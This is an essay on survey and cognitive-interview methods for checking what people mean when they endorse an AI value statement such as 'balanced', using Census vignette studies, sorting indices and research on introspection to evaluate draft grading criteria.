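Interviewers ask surprisingly few questions about meaning. Priede and colleagues describe a 1997 study in which Paul Beatty and two colleagues examined 17 interviews. The interviewers spoke about 35 times per interview on average, but asked only two to six probes about how the person had understood a question or arrived at an answer. They mostly asked for more detail about people's experiences and beliefs, or checked that they had heard correctly. An interview about AI could easily go the same way, with most of the time spent on the participant's opinions of chatbots and hardly any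 on what they took the value statement to mean.

Interviewers can guard against this with a short list of probes. Willis's types of probe include comprehension, paraphrase and confidence probes, and SSRS also asks how well the response options fitted. Scope and counterexample probes are worth adding for value statements, because a principle has to apply to cases that nobody mentioned.

| Probe | What it looks for | Wording for the balance statement |
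|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | The meaning of a particular word | "What does 'balanced' mean to you in this sentence?" |
| Paraphrase | The reading of the sentence as a whole | "Could you say the sentence again in your own words?" |
| Scope | The situations the person had in mind | "What kinds of conversation were you thinking of when you voted, if any?" |
| Counterexample | Exceptions | "Should the AI do this whatever the user asks, or are there questions where it shouldn't?" |
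| Confidence | How settled the reading is | "How sure or unsure are you about what 'all sides' covers?" |
| Response choice | The fit between the person's view and the button | "How well or badly did the buttons fit what you think?" |

Small details of wording keep these probes neutral. "If any" lets a participant admit that no conversation came to mind, which is probably common. The counterexample probe allows for both an exception and no exception because "Can you think of an exception?" implies that there is one, and a participant who wants to help will find one.

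Specific probes seem to work better than vague ones. Priede and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which William Foddy tested scripted probes on eight survey questions, using the probes after participants had answered all the questions. Probes such as "what were you thinking about?" did worse than ones about a named concept, such as what the person understood by "unwell". Priede and colleagues doubt some of his scoring, which counted a probe as failing if a participant had no complaint about the answer options, even though the options may have been fine. They have more confidence in the part on comprehension probes.

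Foddy also found that less educated people had more trouble with some probes, but Priede and colleagues found no link between education and useful answers. The results might differ because only Foddy's participants had to think back over a whole set of questions.

Some probes work better with some people than with others. Caspar and colleagues describe tests of translated letters and brochures for a large US Census Bureau survey. Spanish and Chinese speakers who were asked to paraphrase a question tended to repeat it word for word, while Russian speakers tended to sound confident about everything. An interviewer who gets the sentence back unchanged should not assume the person understood it, and should ask next, "What would the AI have to do?"

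The easiest mistake is to put the draft criterion into the question, as in "So you'd want each side to get the same amount of space?" Most people will say yes, because it sounds fair and the interviewer seems to expect it. Willis usually fixes this by naming all the reasonable possibilities. In his example, "Did you think the question was asking just about physicians?" becomes a question about whether it meant only physicians or any type of health professional. Here, the interviewer could ask, "Would you want each side to get the same amount of space, or different amounts, or doesn't it matter?"

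That is neutral about the amount, but it still prompts the participant to think about space. Willis's designers knew the possible readings of "doctor" fairly well, whereas the developer is still trying to discover the possible readings of "balanced". So it is better to start with "What would the AI have to do for you to call an answer balanced?" and to bring up space only after the participant has had every chance to mention it.

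### An invented interview, coded line by line

In the following invented exchange, the participant is a bookkeeper who pressed "Agree" almost at once. The draft criterion is the same as before: "The response presents at least two opposing positions and gives them equal space."

| Line | What the interviewer did | What the participant said (invented) | Code against the draft criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
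| 1 | Asked him to think aloud while voting | "Yes, agree. Nobody wants a biased one." | Approval. No evidence about positions or space. |
| 2 | Asked what "balanced" means to him | "It isn't pushing me. If it calls one lot reformers and the other lot extremists, it's already picked." | Missing from the criterion: neutral wording. |
| 3 | Asked what the AI would have to do | "Say what the thing is, plainly. Then who's for it and who's against, if people are fighting about it." | Partly supports "two opposing positions", but only where there is a dispute. |
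| 4 | Asked how much it should say about each, if that matters | "However much there is. If one lot has six arguments and the other has one, don't pad it." | Contradicts "equal space". The interviewer raised the subject. |
| 5 | Asked whether this holds whatever the user asks | "Well, not if I ask whether the earth is flat. Hadn't thought of that. Just tell me." | Limits the scope. He worked this out during the interview. |
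| 6 | Asked how sure he is | "About the wording, very. The flat earth thing, I'd have to think." | Firm on neutral wording, tentative on scope. |
| 7 | Asked how well the buttons fitted | "Fine. I'd press it again." | The vote stands, on a reading that the criterion doesn't measure. |

The criterion would pass some responses the interviewee dislikes and fail some he accepts. A response that gives three sentences to the "reformers" and three to the "extremists" would pass but annoy him. He would be content with one that sets out six arguments on one side and one on the other in plain language, but it would fail. One interview can't show how many endorsers think as he does, but it shows that someone can sincerely endorse the sentence and reject half of the criterion drafted from it.

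The methods chapter *Cognitive interviews* suggests sorting findings by the four stages of answering. Here, lines 2 to 5 concern comprehension and line 7 concerns the response. A developer also needs to know whether the participant, in each remark, supports part of the criterion, contradicts part of it, or asks for something it leaves out. The coder should also note whether the participant or the interviewer raised the point. Line 4 would count for more if the participant had complained about padding unprompted.

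Willis thinks written notes are often enough when a team is revising a questionnaire quickly, because transcribing takes so long. For value statements, a transcript is probably worth the time. An interviewer could easily write down "It isn't pushing me" as "wants neutrality" and then summarize that as "wants both sides", repeating the drafter's original mistake.

Coders can also read their own views into a transcript, so a second person should code some of it independently. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

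κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of remarks that both coders label alike, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. If two coders agree on 80% of remarks and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. Priede and colleagues reached 0.875 when a second researcher rated 5% of the English material, but 0.656 on a Finnish interview that one of them had to read in translation. Their coders only rated how useful an answer was. Deciding whether a remark contradicts a criterion is harder, so a developer should expect lower figures, at least at first.

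### Did he mean that when he voted?

When the bookkeeper says "Hadn't thought of that", he tells the interviewer that the exception for a flat earth played no part in his vote. Another participant might have given the same exception smoothly, as though they had had it in mind when they voted, and might have believed that they had.

Willis describes a survey that asked people for the primary reason they had not tested their homes for radon, a radioactive gas. Many had never given it much thought, but few said so. Instead, they tried to oblige by searching for a reason that sounded more respectable. The sponsor agreed to drop the question. Asking "Why did you agree that AI should be balanced?" invites people to search for a respectable reason in the same way, so none of the six probes begins with "why".

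The answers to factual questions can sometimes confirm what probing finds. Another of Willis's examples asked how long someone had used a device such as a cane or a wheelchair. For a person who had used one on and off since around 1960, some participants counted from the first use and answered 30 years. Others added up the periods of actual use and would have said 10. Both readings were reasonable, and they led to different numbers before anyone probed, so the interviewers could be fairly sure that participants had used these readings when they answered.

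A vote on a value statement offers no such check, because people who read the statement differently can vote the same way. If the interviewer later hears two different readings, the votes can't show whether participants already differed when they voted or whether the probes produced the difference. Probing can also make a participant have trouble with a sentence that had seemed clear to them.

So it makes sense to give most weight to what people say early and unprompted, then to their answers to open probes, and least to their answers to probes that name a distinction for them. A distinction that someone first draws during the interview still has some use, because the developer has to decide what the model should do when a user asks whether the earth is flat, and would rather know what the bookkeeper thinks than guess. But this is the bookkeeper's opinion after an hour of questions, and the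 developer shouldn't report it as what he voted for.

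## How does sorting concrete model behaviours show where a principle applies?

The bookkeeper had not thought about the flat earth until the interviewer asked about exceptions. People tend to find it hard to list exceptions to a rule they agree with, but easier to say whether the rule covers a specific case. So after the open questions, the interviewer can present vignettes, each with a user's request and a model's response. The participant sorts the responses into those that follow the principle, those that break it, and those that fall outside it.

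Survey researchers began using vignettes to test questionnaires in the 1980s. The best-documented case concerns a word at least as ordinary as "balanced".

### What counts as working last week?

The Current Population Survey is the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Until 1994, its interviewers asked whether each person in a household had done any work at all in the past week, "not counting work around the house". Even one hour of work for pay or profit counted, as did unpaid work in a family business, but volunteering and housework didn't. Respondents heard none of these rules. Officials had refined the definition over the years but had left the questionnaire largely as it was in the 1940s (Martin, 2006, *Vignettes and Respondent Debriefings for Questionnaire Design and Evaluation*).

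*The Role of Respondent Comprehension and Interviewer Knowledge in CPS Labor Force* (Campanelli, Rothgeb and Martin, 2005, a reissue of a 1989 paper) describes questions that Census Bureau researchers added to the end of the CPS telephone interview in the second half of 1988. Respondents heard short descriptions of marginal cases and said whether the person in each should be reported as working last week. Of 2,298 eligible people, 92% completed the questions. In March 1989, 1,479 of the survey's interviewers classified the same cases on paper, without their manuals.

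| Case | Official answer | Respondents saying "working" | Interviewers saying "working" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan only did volunteer work at a hospital | No | 38% | 4% |
| Amy did 20 hours of accounting for her husband's business, without a paycheck | Yes | 50% | 83% |
| Sam painted a friend's house for two hours and got $20 | Yes | 64% | 93% |
| Sarah cleaned and painted a back room to set up an antique shop | Yes | 59% | 66% |

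Respondents also heard about Laura, who had earned money by donating blood. Only 14% counted that as working, which agrees with the official answer.

In each case, no more than half of respondents gave the wrong answer. But only 8% agreed with the official definition on all five cases, according to Martin, Campanelli and Fay (2007), in *An Application of Rasch Analysis to Questionnaire Design*, first presented in 1990. Five yes-or-no cases allow 32 combinations of answers, and no more than 15% of people gave the same combination. People who gave the most common combination counted everything except the blood donation, and those who gave the next most common, 12% of respondents, counted nothing.

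Answers also varied by age. In the youngest group, 59% counted the hospital volunteer as working, compared with 29% of people in their sixties. This mattered because one person answers for the whole household, so a grandparent with a strict definition of work might leave out a teenager's odd jobs.

The 8% figure doesn't apply to "balanced", because the researchers deliberately picked marginal cases and an easier set would have produced more agreement. But a grader will also face marginal cases. These people would presumably have said yes if asked only whether they knew what "work" meant.

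Giving the same cases to the interviewers showed which mistakes they shared with respondents. Many respondents wrongly counted volunteering, but almost no interviewers did, so an interviewer who heard about it could correct the mistake. However, 36% of respondents and 37% of interviewers wrongly said that George, who had occasionally looked at newspaper ads, was looking for work. Martin concludes that the question needed rewording and that more training could not have solved the problem, because even highly experienced interviewers misread the question.

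Graders have a similar job to these interviewers, so a developer should give the graders the same vignettes as the endorsers. If the endorsers mostly agree about a response and the graders don't, the graders need a clearer criterion. If the endorsers disagree among themselves, clearer instructions to graders will only hide that disagreement.

### A stricter reading is not always a better one

The researchers then rewrote the question to ask about "any work for pay", adding "or profit" if the household had a business. In 1991 they randomly assigned households to the old or new questionnaire and gave vignettes to 624 people after their final interview. Martin and Polivka report in *Diagnostics for Redesigning Survey Questionnaires* how many people counted each case as work.

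| Case | Official answer | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering at a hospital | No | 36% | 4% |
| Looking after a grandson for two days | No | 13% | 2% |
| Painting a friend's house for $20 | Yes | 61% | 71% |
| Tending bar at a party for pay | Yes | 78% | 85% |
| Unpaid accounting for a husband's business | Yes | 46% | 29% |
| Showing houses on commission without a sale | Yes | 89% | 61% |
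| Setting up an antique shop at home | Yes | 47% | 42% |

The new wording made people pay more attention to money. They almost stopped counting volunteers by mistake, but they more often wrongly excluded the unpaid accountant and the estate agent. The share of "yes" answers fell from 53% to 42%, while respondents gave the official answer only slightly more often, 69% of the time on average compared with 67% under the old wording.

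A developer who revises a criterion could easily do the same thing. If "equal space" lets through too many bad responses, adding conditions will reject some of them, but also some responses that the endorsers would accept. To see both effects, the developer needs to test the old and new versions on the same vignettes.

Martin and Polivka also compared the vignette results with what people reported about their own households, and the two matched only partly. The vignettes suggested that the new questionnaire would pick up more casual work, and the share of 16- to 19-year-olds reported as working rose from 40.8% to 45.5%. The vignettes also suggested that it would miss people working on commission, but there was little sign of this. Reports of self-employment and unpaid work in family businesses rose, because the new questionnaire asked about such businesses directly instead of relying on people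 to think of them.

The vignettes gave similar results in 1988 and 1991 when they followed the old wording, which suggests that they measure something fairly stable. The exception was the antique shop, which fell from 59% to 47%. In 1988 people heard about it straight after the blood donation, which may have made setting up a shop look more like work by comparison. Because order can affect answers, an interviewer with six model responses should shuffle them for each participant.

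A developer could also make use of this sensitivity to wording. Half the participants could sort responses under the original public statement about "both sides of the political spectrum", and half under the merged principle about "all sides of a situation". If the two groups sorted the same responses differently, that would be evidence that the merging changed what people thought the statement required.

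### Some people say yes to nearly everything

Martin and colleagues wondered whether some people simply understood "work" better than others. They tested this with the Rasch model, which treats the odds of a "yes" as a product of two numbers:

P(yes) / P(no) = *a* × *x*

Each case has a number, *a*, which is higher if most people would call the case work, and each person has a number, *x*, which is higher if they call more things work.

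Leaving out the blood donation, 352 people said yes to all four remaining cases. If each person's answers had been unrelated to one another, only about 134 would have done so. Another 224 said no to all four, compared with an expected 80. So people differed consistently in how inclusive they were, but there was no sign of a general tendency to be right.

This didn't fully explain people's answers. They also tended to treat certain pairs of cases alike, such as the accounting and the antique shop, perhaps because neither brought in immediate cash. The blood donation didn't belong on the same scale. The 1991 data, with a somewhat different set of cases, fitted well without any general tendency to be inclusive.

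But the possibility that a participant will say "follows" to everything is enough to affect the choice of vignettes. If the draft criterion passed five responses out of six, that participant would agree with it five times, and the criterion would look excellent. Martin and colleagues recommend including equal numbers of cases whose correct answers are "yes" and "no". A value statement has no correct answers to balance, but the developer can include equal numbers of responses that the draft criterion passes and fails.

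The blood donation case also suggests why a sorting task needs a third category, for model responses that the principle has nothing to do with. The Census respondents could only say yes or no.

### Building vignettes from model responses

Eleanor Gerber's research on how people decide who lives where, described by Martin, is a good guide to writing vignettes. Gerber first interviewed 25 people, many of whom had no settled home, and then turned their situations into vignettes for other people to judge. One woman had been staying at a friend's place since December, with her things packed at the door. In the vignette she became "Mary", whose suitcases have been at the front door for five months, and people had to judge whether her friend should count her as usually living there.

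Gerber used real situations because she wanted people to reason as they would in real life. A developer can likewise start with responses that a model has produced and edit them lightly. Responses written from scratch to illustrate bias are likely to be caricatures, and people's reactions to caricatures are easy to predict without an interview.

She also kept the words "living" and "staying" out of her descriptions so that participants would supply their own. The Census researchers removed the word "work" from the volunteering case for a similar reason, though about the same share of people counted volunteering as work with or without it. Likewise, a vignette about balance shouldn't begin with the model announcing a balanced overview, which models tend to do.

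Then Gerber changed the details. One participant thought a man lived where he ate and slept. When Gerber asked about a man who ate at his wife's house but always slept at his mother's, the participant said that was weird, but that he lived at his mother's. So sleeping mattered more than eating, at least to this person. Researchers with larger samples often vary the features systematically across vignettes so they can estimate the effect of each one.

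Changing one feature at a time means holding the others steady, including ones that seem irrelevant. In the 1991 study, half the participants heard about "Amy" doing her husband's accounts and half about "Joe" doing his wife's, and participants were more likely to count Amy as working than Joe. With model responses, a longer answer can look more thorough, and a participant may think a response is fair because it leans their way politically. If a vignette favours one side of a dispute, half the participants could see an otherwise identical version that favours the other.

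The six invented vignettes below are for the balance principle, and all involve sugary drinks. The responses are about 150 words long, except for the refusal, which is shorter because a refusal of that length would look odd.

| | User's request | Model's response |
|---|---|---|
| A | Should our city tax sugary drinks? | Gives equal space to the cases for and against |
| B | Do sugary drinks contribute to tooth decay? | Gives equal space to the settled fact and to its denial |
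| C | Should our city tax sugary drinks? | Gives both sides, then more space to the one the evidence favours |
| D | Write the case for a sugary drinks tax, for my debate club. | Writes a one-sided brief, as asked |
| E | Should our city tax sugary drinks? | Gives equal space, but calls supporters "health advocates" and opponents "industry shills" |
| F | Should our city tax sugary drinks? | Declines to discuss the subject and gives no information |

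The equal treatment of the tax (A) and the refusal (F) are meant to be clear cases. If many people sorted them unexpectedly, they might have misunderstood the task, or the developer might have misunderstood the principle. The other four are closer to the border. A, B and E meet the draft criterion, which requires at least two opposing positions with equal space, and C, D and F do not, so the set is balanced, as Martin and colleagues recommend.

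The psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied children's moral judgment by telling them stories, asked whether their opinions about stories had "the least connection with child morality". The problem is smaller here because a grader will also judge written responses, so the participant's task is almost the same. However, the participant did not ask the question and does not need the answer, so they may be more patient with a useless response than a real user would be.

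Participants seem to cope well with vignettes. In a later study by Gerber, only one of the 37 interviews had to end early because the person didn't understand the task. But when she asked people for facts about themselves after the vignettes, some made up answers, apparently because they were still thinking in hypotheticals. So the interviewer should ask about the participant's own experience with chatbots before the sorting starts.

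### Does it follow the principle, or do you like it?

If the interviewer shows someone the debate brief and asks "Is this okay?", they may say yes because it is just what the user wanted. This doesn't mean they think it is balanced. So the interviewer needs two separate questions:

1. "Going only by this statement, does the response follow it, break it, or is the statement not about this kind of case?"
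2. "Whatever you said before, should the AI respond like this?"

People should ideally sort all six responses before starting on the second question. Otherwise they may adjust one answer to fit the other, because it feels inconsistent to say that a response breaks a good rule but is still fine.

Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) begin *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* with an example where the two answers differ. A student asks for more time on a thesis after a family emergency. The teacher is away, and an AI assistant handling the teacher's email refuses because the teacher values consistency and has turned down similar requests. The refusal followed the teacher's rule, but the teacher would have disapproved of it and said yes this time.

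The scale they developed measures whether users feel that a system shares their values, which is a different question, but their distinction between preferences and values is relevant here. They treat preferences between outputs as evidence about values, not as interchangeable with them. They cite a review of 94 papers on AI value alignment, 82% of which used preferences as a stand-in for values. A developer who asks only whether people like each response will make the same substitution.

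The two answers are often more useful together than either is alone. Someone who says that the refusal follows the principle but disapproves of the refusal may think that silence is perfectly balanced but helps no one. That complaint is about helpfulness, so it belongs under another principle. Someone who says that the debate brief breaks the principle but approves of the brief has found an exception, or thinks that the user's wishes matter more than balance. A criterion meant to measure balance should rely mainly on whether people think the behaviour follows the principle, but what the model should do also depends on whether they approve of it.

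### Six responses and 24 people

Suppose 24 people who endorsed the balance statement sort the six responses. In these invented figures, "breaks" and "falls outside" both count as not following.

| Response | Said "follows" | Draft criterion | Judgments that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Equal space on a tax dispute | 22 | Pass | 22 |
| B. Equal space for a settled fact and its denial | 6 | Pass | 6 |
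| C. Both sides, then more space for the one the evidence favours | 17 | Fail | 7 |
| D. One-sided brief that the user asked for | 11 | Fail | 13 |
| E. Equal space but loaded wording | 4 | Pass | 4 |
| F. Refusal without information | 3 | Fail | 21 |
| Total | 63 of 144 | | 73 of 144 (51%) |

A participant who said "follows" for all six responses would match the criterion on three, and so would one who never said it. So 51% is about what participants would score without reading the responses. A rule that failed every response would do slightly better, matching 81 judgments (56%).

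No pass-or-fail rule applied to everyone could match 100% of the judgments, because the participants disagree with one another about these responses. A rule that sided with the majority on every response would match 111 judgments, or 77%. The gap between 51% and 77% is therefore due to the criterion, and the remaining 23% is due to the participants' disagreement.

These percentages don't predict how often the criterion would match judgments in real conversations, because four of the six responses were chosen as likely to cause problems. If users only asked about tax disputes and the model always gave each side equal space, the criterion would match about 92% of judgments.

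The individual mismatches are more useful than the total. Of the 24 participants, 18 rejected giving equal space to the denial that sugary drinks contribute to tooth decay (B). The criterion doesn't say which topics it covers, and most of these participants think that matters. The developer should check which kind of "no" they gave. If they said the response falls outside the principle, the criterion should not apply to settled facts. If they said it breaks the principle, giving equal space to a denial should count against a response.

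The criterion failed worst on the response about "industry shills" (E), which it passed even though 20 people rejected it. The bookkeeper made the same complaint. A grader who counts positions and compares paragraph lengths can't notice this problem.

The draft makes the opposite mistake with the response that gives more space to the better-supported side (C). Most people accepted it, so a strict rule of equal length seems wrong, but it is less clear what they liked about it. They may think that space should follow the evidence, or they may accept almost anything as long as both sides come first. Testing a version that omits the weaker side's case would help distinguish these explanations.

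The refusal (F) fails the criterion, and 21 of the participants also rejected it, but possibly for a different reason. It fails the criterion because it doesn't contain two positions, while the participants may have rejected it because it was unhelpful. A longer refusal that named the two positions in a sentence each and then declined to say more would pass the criterion, but the same 21 people might still find it unhelpful.

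### Why did the debate brief split them?

Eleven people said that the one-sided brief (D) follows the principle, and 13 said it doesn't. This split is too close to justify failing such responses, because the majority would have reversed if two of the 13 had answered differently.

The two groups may be applying the principle to different things. Some may look only at the text, which is plainly one-sided. Others may look at how the AI behaves towards its users, and consider it even-handed if it would write the opposing brief just as readily. If so, the phrase "balanced information" doesn't specify whether each response should be balanced or the system as a whole.

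The second question, about approval, should help here. If most of the 13 also think the AI should write the brief, everybody wants roughly the same behaviour and they disagree only about what to call it, so the developer can write an exception with some confidence. If most of the 13 think the AI should refuse or add the other side, people disagree about the behaviour itself. Somebody then has to choose, and should openly call it their choice instead of presenting it as what the public wanted.

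This vignette also can't show whether people were reacting to the request or the response, because it differs from the equal treatment of the tax in both. Two more vignettes would fix this: one with the same brief in reply to a neutral question, and one with a two-sided answer to the request for a brief. If nearly everyone rejects the unrequested brief, the request made the difference for the 11 who accepted the requested one.

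Asking for reasons helps too. In the 1991 Census study, interviewers asked people why they had classified each case the way they did. Under the old wording, 12% rejected the antique shop because it was "work around the house", a phrase the designers had included to exclude housework. Percentages alone would not have shown that reason. Asking "why" is less risky when people have the response in front of them than when they are explaining an old vote, although "What in this response made you say that?" is safer still. Martin is more sceptical about asking how sure people are. An analysis of the labour-force vignettes in 1991 found no correlation between people's confidence and how well their answers matched the official definitions, because people seldom doubt their own readings.

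With only 24 participants, the developer can also list each person's six answers side by side. The totals don't show whether the seven who rejected extra space for the stronger case are among the 13 who rejected the brief. If they are, some participants may read the principle as requiring strictly equal time, and the draft criterion suits them fairly well. If they aren't, the two disagreements probably have different causes.

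To estimate shares for endorsers in general, the developer would need to give the sorting task to a larger and more representative sample. *Determining Which Questions Are Best* (Esposito, Campanelli and colleagues, 1991) describes debriefing studies like the Census ones as moving the cognitive laboratory into the field. Most of the debriefings that Martin reports took no more than five to eight minutes. Reading six model responses would probably take longer than hearing a few sentences about Sam and his paintbrush.

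### Which principle does this behaviour belong to?

A constitution has many principles, and people may place a behaviour under a different one than the developer intended. They might see loaded wording, for example, as a failure of balance, respect or accuracy. The interviewer can find out which by listing several principles and asking which one applies most to each behaviour.

Psychologists do something similar when they develop questionnaires. Anderson and Gerbing (1991), in *Predicting the Performance of Measures in a Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, proposed asking a small group to sort questionnaire items by the concept that each seems to measure, and calculating two indices from the result. The proportion of substantive agreement is

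*p* = *n*_c / *N*

where *N* is the number of sorters and *n*_c is the number who chose the intended concept. The substantive-validity coefficient is

*c* = (*n*_c − *n*_o) / *N*

where *n*_o is the number who chose the most popular other concept.

The developer has put the behaviour "The AI calls each group by the name its own members use" under balance. Suppose 24 people sort it, and 15 choose balance, 6 choose respect and 3 choose something else. Then *p* = 15/24 = 0.625 and *c* = (15 − 6)/24 = 0.375. Most people put the behaviour where the developer did, but a quarter put it under respect. If the numbers for balance and respect were swapped, *c* would be −0.375, and the developer should probably move the behaviour.

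Anderson and Gerbing tested the method on measures of impulsivity that had already been through a confirmatory factor analysis, a statistical check of whether answers to a set of items group together as expected from the theory. Their results from two samples of 20 sorters supported using the coefficient, so a fairly small group can give useful warnings about questionnaire items. Whether this also works for model behaviours is unknown.

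*Content Validation Guidelines* (2024) provides benchmarks for judging such results, based on 112 published scales and 6,240 online participants. It distinguishes correspondence, which is how well items match the definition of their concept, from distinctiveness, which is how much better they match that definition than the definitions of related concepts. The first index above roughly measures correspondence, and the second roughly measures distinctiveness. The benchmarks come from organizational research, where concepts have written definitions that sorters can consult. A principle like "be respectful" usually has no such definition, so a developer shouldn't expect scores as high.

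Both indices depend on which principles are on the list. If the developer removed respect, some of the six people who chose it would presumably choose balance instead, and both scores would rise even though nobody had changed their mind about the behaviour. The second index also counts only the most popular of the rival principles. If the nine people who didn't choose balance had split evenly among three other principles, *c* would be 0.5 instead of 0.375, even though just as many people disagreed with the developer.

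Making people choose one principle also hides overlap. Someone may think fair names are equally a matter of balance and respect, and a low score would then wrongly suggest confusion. The indices also can't show whether people think the behaviour follows the principle or breaks it. Everybody might agree that the tooth decay response is about balance, while 18 of them think it gets balance wrong.

The indices also measure one behaviour at a time, so they can't show what is missing from the set. If a developer wrote ten behaviours about equal space and every sorter assigned all ten to balance, each behaviour would score a perfect 1 on both indices, even if none of them covered loaded wording.

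## Can people report accurately what they meant?

An interviewer who asks the bookkeeper what he means by "balanced" assumes that he knows and can say. Psychologists have good reasons to doubt that people can reliably report their own thinking.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which researchers had deliberately influenced people's judgments and so knew the cause. Participants often could not identify the influence, and some did not realise that their judgment had changed. In one experiment, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote an essay against their own opinion. Those who believed they had chosen to write it moved towards the essay's position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as if they had always held it. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately.

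The same thing could easily happen in a long interview about balance, where a participant may mistake a newly formed view for the one they held when they voted.

Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people explain a judgment by choosing a cause that seems plausible, rather than by remembering how they made it. If the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, they will name it even if they remember nothing. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the person has remembered their own thinking.

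### Defending a view they had just rejected

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test this with moral statements. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a survey on a clipboard, asking them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The other half rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

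Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off. This exposed another set of statements, some of them reversed so that "forbidden" had become "permitted", while the participants' ratings stayed where they were.

The experimenter then asked participants to read three statements aloud and explain their ratings. Two of the three now meant the opposite of the statements participants had rated. To make sure nobody had misread the scale, the experimenter also put the attitude into words, asking, for example, "so you do agree that...?"

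After dropping neutral ratings and technical failures, the researchers had 271 reversals to analyse. Participants caught 44% of those involving principles and 50% of those involving current issues. These rates are generous because they include people who mentioned a suspicion only when the experimenter explained the trick afterwards. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and they often argued coherently for the view they had just rejected.

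Most people who missed a reversal had expressed a fairly definite view, since the ratings on missed reversals averaged 2.8 or 7.2, depending on the direction. Even when they had chosen 1 or 9, people missed the reversal 31% of the time. Those who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. Politically active people caught more reversals of current issues than of general principles. This suggests that having argued about a specific question helps, but few people have ever argued about whether a chatbot should be balanced.

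The experiment by Hall and colleagues gives at least as much reason to doubt the vote as the interview. If someone presses "Agree" and would defend the opposite statement five minutes later, a developer learns rather little from the "Agree". So the experiment doesn't justify skipping the interviews and relying on the votes.

### Explaining a vote and applying a word

Ericsson and Simon, whose theory underlies thinking aloud, were more optimistic. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, takes their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of how polarised psychologists had become about introspection. But the pair defended only some kinds of report. According to Conrad, Blair and Tracy, in *Verbal Reports Are Data!*, Ericsson and Simon held that thinking aloud leaves the task unchanged if the task is mainly verbal and people report only what is in their working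 memory, without explaining or evaluating it.

Conrad, Blair and Tracy illustrate the limits of what people can report with the example of someone lost in Paris. The person could describe finding the Eiffel Tower on a map and planning a route to the Louvre, because they hold each step in mind for a moment, but not how they recognised the tower. Understanding a familiar word is more like recognising the tower, which is one reason people say so little when they think aloud about the balance statement.

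Talking may also change the thinking it is supposed to reveal. Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies in a 2011 meta-analysis, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* The studies covered almost 3,500 people and compared performance with and without talking. Just thinking aloud made practically no difference on average (a correlation of −0.03), but describing or explaining one's thoughts changed performance, generally for the better.

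An average effect near zero can hide exceptions. Conrad, Blair and Tracy cite an experiment by Russo and colleagues in which thinking aloud made people worse at mental arithmetic and better at a gambling task. Performing such tasks is also quite different from forming an opinion. In Wilson and Schooler's study of strawberry jam, people who only rated the jams agreed closely with experts, while people who first wrote down reasons for their preferences agreed little with the experts. Giving reasons goes beyond thinking aloud, so the study fits the distinction that Fox and colleagues draw. It also supports letting people vote before asking them for reasons.

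Asking for reasons is different from asking what a word covers. People asked "Why did you agree?" have to report what caused a past event in their heads. If they're asked "Would an answer about the flat earth need to give both sides?", they have to apply a word to a case, which they can do without knowing how they do it, just as they can tell you whether a stool is a chair. Nisbett and Wilson quote the psychologist George Miller's view that the results of thinking appear in consciousness and the process does not. A judgment about the flat earth is a result, so their argument does little to undermine questions about coverage, as long as the interviewer doesn't treat the answer as an account of what caused the vote.

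The distinction helps less against choice blindness. Hall and colleagues asked people to explain their ratings, so the strange arguments they collected answer a "why" question. But their participants also failed to notice that the sentence had changed. Someone who doesn't notice "forbidden" turning into "permitted" may not remember whether they took "both sides" to mean two political parties. That makes any report of an earlier reading doubtful, even if the reading was only a few minutes ago, and is another reason to ask how people read the sentence in front of them.

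They could still be making up that reading on the spot, which the clipboard experiment didn't test. A developer could test this by having the interviewer read back the participant's own paraphrase late in the session with one detail reversed, then explain the deception as Hall and colleagues did. For example, if the bookkeeper had said that a weak case shouldn't be padded, the interviewer would tell him he had said that every side should get the same space. If most participants objected, the developer could have some confidence that they held the readings they had given. If half of them accepted the reversed version, the readings would be too weakly held to base a criterion on.

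### What the interviewer hears

Somebody also has to interpret what participants say. In *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews*, Conrad and Blair (2004) had eight interviewers conduct five interviews each about the same 49 survey questions, roughly half of them on opinions. Four were experienced and worked in their usual way. The other four had less experience and learned to probe only if the participant showed a sign of trouble, such as a long pause or a changed answer. Four coders then listened to all 40 interviews and noted where they heard a problem.

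Interviewers and coders often disagreed about the same recording. For agreement on whether a participant had any problem with a question, the average kappa was only 0.31 (0.24 for the experienced interviewers and 0.38 for the restricted method).

The number of problems counted depended heavily on how many coders had to agree. At least one coder heard a problem 0.42 times per question, at least two heard the same one 0.09 times, and all four heard the same one 0.004 times. Over 40 interviews, that is roughly 820 problems if one coder is enough and 8 if all four must agree.

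Part of the trouble seems to be probing. The experienced interviewers probed about four times as often and reported 1.5 times as many problems. In 36% of their probes, they asked what a term meant although the participant had shown no sign of misunderstanding it, compared with 5% under the restricted method. One interviewer asked what "just a family matter" meant in a question about how the police treat domestic violence, although the participant had just paraphrased the question well. Conrad and Blair point out that someone can understand a phrase well enough to answer a question and still struggle to define it. When a participant struggles in this way, a listener can't tell whether the interviewer has found a problem or created one.

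The two groups of interviewers differed in experience as well as method, so method alone may not explain the difference in their results. But Conrad and Blair (2009), in *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews*, found the same pattern. When interviewers probed beyond what participants had said, they tended to report problems that most of the independent judges did not hear. The judges still reached fairly consistent conclusions about which questions most needed repair. A developer could therefore trust interviews to show, for example, that "balanced" causes more trouble than "accurate", while being more careful about concluding that any one person had a particular difficulty.

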